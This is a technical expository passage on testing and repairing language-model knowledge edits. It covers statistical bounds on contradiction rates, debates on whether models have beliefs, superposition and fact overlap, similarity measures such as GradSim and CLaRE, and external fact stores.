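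If a sample contains no contradictions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how common they are. Let $p$ be the share of possible tests that would reveal a contradiction. Then $n$ independent random tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

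The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

A rate of 0.3% can still mean many contradictions. A list of 10,000 claims has about 50 million pairs, so if the tests were random pairs from that list, a 0.3% rate would mean about 150,000 contradictory pairs. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need to run about 3 million tests without finding a contradiction, and no number of tests would lower it to zero.

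The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions from a large geography quiz in which one question in 10,000 concerns the Eiffel Tower. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 questions concerns the tower. Even if the model contradicted itself every time the tower came up, the test would probably miss these contradictions.

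The tester can deal with this by sampling separately at different distances from the edit. *RippleBench* (2025) describes an automatic way to build such tests, with questions grouped by how close they are in meaning to a chosen concept. It applied the method to unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge, in four families of models. How the damage changed with distance depended mostly on the unlearning method and much less on the model. If edits behave similarly, a developer could learn from one model where a method tends to do damage, then sample more heavily there in the next. With 300 clean tests at each distance, each bound would be 1%.

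The bound relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the questions are independent, which McNemar's test also assumes. If 1,000 questions cover only 50 subjects, they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would. The second is that the scoring detects every contradiction. If a judge model detects only 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%.

A tester can instead search for weak points, for example by having another model choose each question after reading the previous answers. This should find contradictions faster, and one clear example is enough to show that an update has a problem. But if the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the questions were not a random sample.

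### Whether contradictory answers are contradictory beliefs

Even when a test finds two incompatible answers, the tester may not know what they show about the model. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems, and the last four are doubts about whether language models have beliefs that an edit can change.

#### Agents or simulators of agents

A language model learns from text by many authors, and it predicts text better if it can represent who is writing. On one view, the model therefore simulates agents and has no beliefs of its own, and any beliefs belong to the author it is currently imitating. An edit request doesn't specify an author, so it is unclear whose beliefs the edit should change. This could explain why edits fail in new contexts. For example, an edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when it writes like an encyclopedia and in Paris when it writes like a travel blogger.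 On this view, the two simulated authors disagree, but each may still be consistent.

Hofweber and colleagues give the usual reply, that training on human ratings for truthfulness can give a model beliefs of its own. They suggest two other ways truth could become part of a model's purpose. A camera or other sensor could make its internal states respond to the world, or developers could train it on text they selected for being true. Text that only happened to be true would not be enough, because their argument is about what the internal states are for.

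Hase and colleagues accept that training on ratings has some effect but point out that nobody knows how much. A model that contradicts itself after an edit may therefore still be faithfully reproducing inconsistent text. A tester can look for this by asking for the same author's view in every question. Simulation of different authors is a plausible explanation if the contradictions then disappear, and a weaker one if they remain.

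#### Agents or databases

Other researchers describe language models as knowledge bases, which people use to store and look up information. A knowledge base does not aim to be truthful or consistent. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point with tracks in the snow, from which an observer can learn which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing. If models are like this, the people who built a model are at fault for its contradictions and responsible for removing them.

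Training for truthfulness also counts against the view that a model is a database, since it gives the model a goal beyond storage. Contradictory answers are a problem for users whether or not the model has beliefs, so the question matters more for repair than for testing. Developers who think of the model as a database should expect to correct each consequence of an edit themselves, whereas a model with beliefs might be able to work out some of them.

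#### Whether training uses any process of belief revision

Even a model with coherent beliefs may lack a mechanism for revising them that an edit could use. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and training on human ratings uses a fixed set of judgments, so neither requires the model to take in new information over time and revise its existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues accept that if a model can be coherent, some setting of its weights should correspond to a coherent set of beliefs that includes the new fact, but they doubt that a few training steps on one sentence would produce those weights.

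A 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, cited by Hase and colleagues, offers some evidence on the other side. It found that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learned more from reliable sources, whose data had been useful for predicting later data, than from noisy ones. The study attributes this to meta-learning, meaning that the models had learned something about how to learn. A model that favored reliable sources would be weighing evidence in a rudimentary way, as a rational agent should.

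This is a reason to doubt that training ignores the quality of information, but trusting the right source is only part of belief revision. A model could accept a reliable report that the tower has moved to Rome and still place it in France. Models also seem to be inconsistent in judging sources. Hase and colleagues note that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when they answer from retrieved documents.

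A better experiment would test the fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a new fact from a reliable source and another copy on the same fact from an unreliable source, adjusting the amount of training until both copies stated the fact equally often. If the fact's consequences showed up in a wider range of answers from the copy trained on the reliable source, the training would have done more than make that copy memorise the fact.

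#### Confidence in words or in probabilities

A model's token probabilities and its written words can indicate different degrees of confidence. On some benchmarks, training on human ratings has made the token probabilities less accurate as measures of confidence. Hase and colleagues see no easy way to tell which of the two reflects the knowledge stored in the model, because that would require identifying that knowledge first.

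Hofweber and colleagues reply with a definition that extends the simple yes-or-no reading. Ask the model, "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it could agree, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". Then do the same for all the ways in which it could disagree. The credence is

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{probability of agreeing}}{\text{probability of agreeing} + \text{probability of disagreeing}}.$$

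Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.40, other ways of agreeing have 0.20, "no" has 0.25 and evasive answers have 0.15. Leaving out the evasive answers, the credence is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. A tester who compared only "yes" with "no" would get 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62.

The definition excludes answers such as "I am quite sure that the tower is in Rome", because they also describe the model's own confidence. This keeps the model's stated confidence separate from its credence, so the two can be compared. If a model writes that it is certain but has a credence of 0.6, Hofweber and colleagues would count the mismatch as a further kind of incoherence.

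This gives testers a number they can calculate for any claim and compare before and after an update, but it does not show that the number measures what the model believes. Hofweber and colleagues say the definition covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

### Many facts in the same weights

Even if a tester knew exactly what a model believed, changing one belief could disturb unrelated ones. The main explanation is superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "is written in French". Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the network adds the directions of the features that are present. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with existing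 ones.

A layer with two dimensions and three features shows how this works. Place the three directions at equal angles, 120 degrees apart. If the features have values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, a reading along the first direction gives

$$f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_3.$$

If only the second feature is present, with a value of 1, the reading is −0.5 when it should be zero. The network can correct this by treating every negative reading as zero. But if both features are present, the reading is 0.5 when it should be 1. Overlap causes little error as long as few features occur together, which is usually the case in language. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that under this condition the number of features a layer can hold and read back grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

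Superposition is well established in small artificial networks but harder to measure in language models. Shi and colleagues warn that neurons which respond to several unrelated features do not prove superposition, because they can also appear in a network whose feature directions don't overlap but aren't aligned with individual neurons. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) notes that nobody knows the full set of features in realistic data, and gets around this by fixing the features in advance. There is some evidence of superposition in real models. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), earlier research on four families of open models found strong superposition, with the squared overlap between directions inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

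#### Overlap between facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, applied the idea to knowledge editing. They start from the shift that a ROME edit causes in other subjects with overlapping keys, and add up these shifts over a series of edits. If $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes for its own subject, and $p_{ij}$ is the overlap between that subject and an old fact $j$, the total shift for the old fact after $n$ edits is

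$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i.$$

The overlap between every pair of 128 facts from CounterFact was calculated in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped heavily. Larger models in the same family tended to have less overlap, and within a model the later layers had more.

Hu and colleagues' most striking example concerns the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. The overlap between them was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. They suggest that such pairs overlap because the facts are closely related. A simpler explanation may be that the first layer responds mainly to the names' shared ending,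 because it has had little chance to combine a word with its context. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also share an ending and have an overlap of 1.00. Editing methods usually work in later layers, where a shared ending would matter less.

Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" why long runs of edits fail. Their formula shows that overlap must cause some interference, but their main experiments measure overlap, not the answers of edited models. They also expect the interference to build up in proportion to the number of edits, which is the worst case. Suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each overlap with an old fact by 0.01. The shifts add up to ten times the size of one edit if they all point the same way, but only about a third of its size if they point in random directions, because they then mostly cancel.

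Fine-tuning may have the same problem. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) attributes the loss of old knowledge during continued training to features competing for limited space.

### What overlap can predict

If overlap causes side effects, a tester should be able to measure it before an edit and predict which facts are at risk. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried this with gradients. The gradient for a fact shows how each weight would have to change to make the model's answer more probable. If two facts have similar gradients, training on one should also move the other. They measured the similarity between an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$ as the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

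$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. For the consequences in RippleEdits that should change, similarity was strongly correlated with success, with a correlation of up to 0.85. For the facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation.

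Gradients also help explain why an edited model can assert both a claim and its negation. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the claim and its negation were very similar, so an edit that strengthened one also strengthened the other. The paper's abstract attributes its failure cases to low similarity, which does not fit this case. But between Chinese and English, similarity was close to zero and edits mostly failed to carry over. A tester with a bilingual model should therefore ask about the edited fact in both languages.

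Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare activations instead. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for two subjects, taken from the last of the layers that matter most for recalling facts. It needs no gradients, so it is almost three times as fast as GradSim and takes up a few kilobytes per fact. They tested both measures on three models and five editing methods, using 1,000 pairs per model, each with one edited and one unedited fact. CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change in the unedited fact was 0.70 to 0.92, while GradSim's was 0.31 to 0.69.

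Those correlations may be higher than everyday use would produce. The pairs cover a wide range of changes by design, which tends to raise a correlation. In a random sample, most changes might be small and harder to rank. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama 3. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the overall shift in the model's output, and another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what should be the same test.

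The results on gradients seem to conflict, since Qin and colleagues found no correlation for facts that should stay the same. One likely reason is that they recorded whether the right answer became more or less probable, whereas Baser and colleagues measured only the size of the change. Overlap may predict how much the answer's probability changes but not whether it rises or falls. Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-J are also mixed. Facts whose weights had tended to change together in pretraining were more likely to change correctly together, but the link with unwanted damage was weaker. Wanted changes were most common when the keys of the related facts were moderately close. When the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers, these changes could become less common.

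A tester can still use overlap to choose which facts to test. Baser and colleagues mapped 11,427 facts and found that in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of them. One cluster held 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Tests that cover only the edited subject, or only facts close to it in meaning, would miss many of these. But a high score doesn't predict whether the new answer will be wrong or contradict anything, and facts with low scores may also be affected. All three studies found correlations, and none changed the overlap to see whether the side effects changed with it.

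#### Whether better storage would solve the problem

Hu and colleagues suggest editing larger models, which have less overlap, or separating a model's knowledge into parts before editing it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment similar to the second approach, using a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions. Researchers split the underlying model's activations into features, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to professions. In Pythia-70M, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing the same number of random features had no effect. This is encouraging, but the experiment removed an unwanted cue from a classifier rather than replacing a fact. Features are also an unstable basis for editing because repeated runs of the same method can split a model differently.

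Even perfect storage would not remove every contradiction. An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would leave the tower's country as France, as AlphaEdit leaves the facts it protects unchanged. The results of Qin and colleagues suggest that some of the spread to related facts that testers want may even depend on overlap in how facts are stored.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

If weights cannot show why a model holds a belief, a developer can keep the beliefs somewhere that can. Computer scientists built truth maintenance systems for this purpose in the 1970s and 1980s, and Almeida and Casals trace their influence on later theories of belief revision. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief. Some beliefs are premises, which need no reason, and the rest depend on other beliefs. This is how such a system would handle the tower edit:

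| Belief | Recorded reason | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | Premise | The user withdraws it |
| Paris is in France | Premise | Stays |
| The tower is in France | The tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France | The system withdraws it |
| The tower is in Rome | New premise | The user adds it |
| Rome is in Italy | Premise | Stays |
| The tower is in Italy | The tower is in Rome, and Rome is in Italy | The system adds it |

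If a belief has two independent reasons and loses one, the system keeps the belief. If two beliefs break a declared rule, the system traces them back to their premises, and the user or a program chooses which premise to give up. The record also captures the difference between Abe and Bob, who held the same beliefs about a steel subsidy for different reasons. A variant called an assumption-based system records every set of assumptions that would support each belief. This makes alternatives easy to compare, but in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially.

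A system that records the reasons for each belief can guarantee that it drops any belief whose recorded reasons are all gone. It can't account for reasons that nobody recorded or contradictions that nobody declared, and it doesn't show that the premises are true. The larger obstacle to using this with a language model is that someone has to supply the reasons. The model can write out reasons for its answers, but these may not be what produced the answers.

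A simpler option is to keep the facts in an external store that the system consults when it answers. When a user asks about the Eiffel Tower, a search program finds the record that places the tower in Rome and adds that record to the prompt. The developer can list every record, check the records against each other and undo a change exactly. A controller like OneEdit's could check new facts as they arrive, without assuming that the weights match the records.

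These guarantees end where the model starts to write, as the last column shows.

| Arrangement | What it can guarantee | Where a conflict can return |
|---|---|---|
| Truth maintenance system | No belief outlives all its recorded reasons | Missing reasons and undeclared rules |
| Store that the model reads before answering | The records obey the declared rules, and every change is reversible | The search misses a record, or the model misreads it, ignores it or adds old knowledge |
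| Store that software queries, with the model only translating the question | The same query always gets the same answer | The model mistranslates the question, or the store has no answer |

The search may miss the record if the question doesn't name the tower. For example, if a user asks what to see near the Trocadéro in Paris, the model may recommend the Eiffel Tower from memory. Even with the record in front of it, the model may misinterpret it, as Baser and colleagues point out, or rely on its stored knowledge instead, as GPT-5.2 often did when a passage made implausible claims. It can also mix the two by placing the tower in Rome and then suggesting a cruise on the Seine. According to Hu and colleagues, methods that store every edit explicitly also tend to generalise poorly, and the store keeps growing.

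Software that answers directly from the store avoids most of this, but it can answer only what the store covers. Most developers also want the model's general knowledge, so they have to accept some risk that the two will conflict. They can measure that risk more easily than they can check an edit to the weights, by asking each question with and without the record in the prompt and comparing the answers. If the model gives the old answer both times, the record had no effect. If it answers "Rome" with the record but still describes the view over Paris, the contradiction comes from the weights, and changing the store will not remove it.
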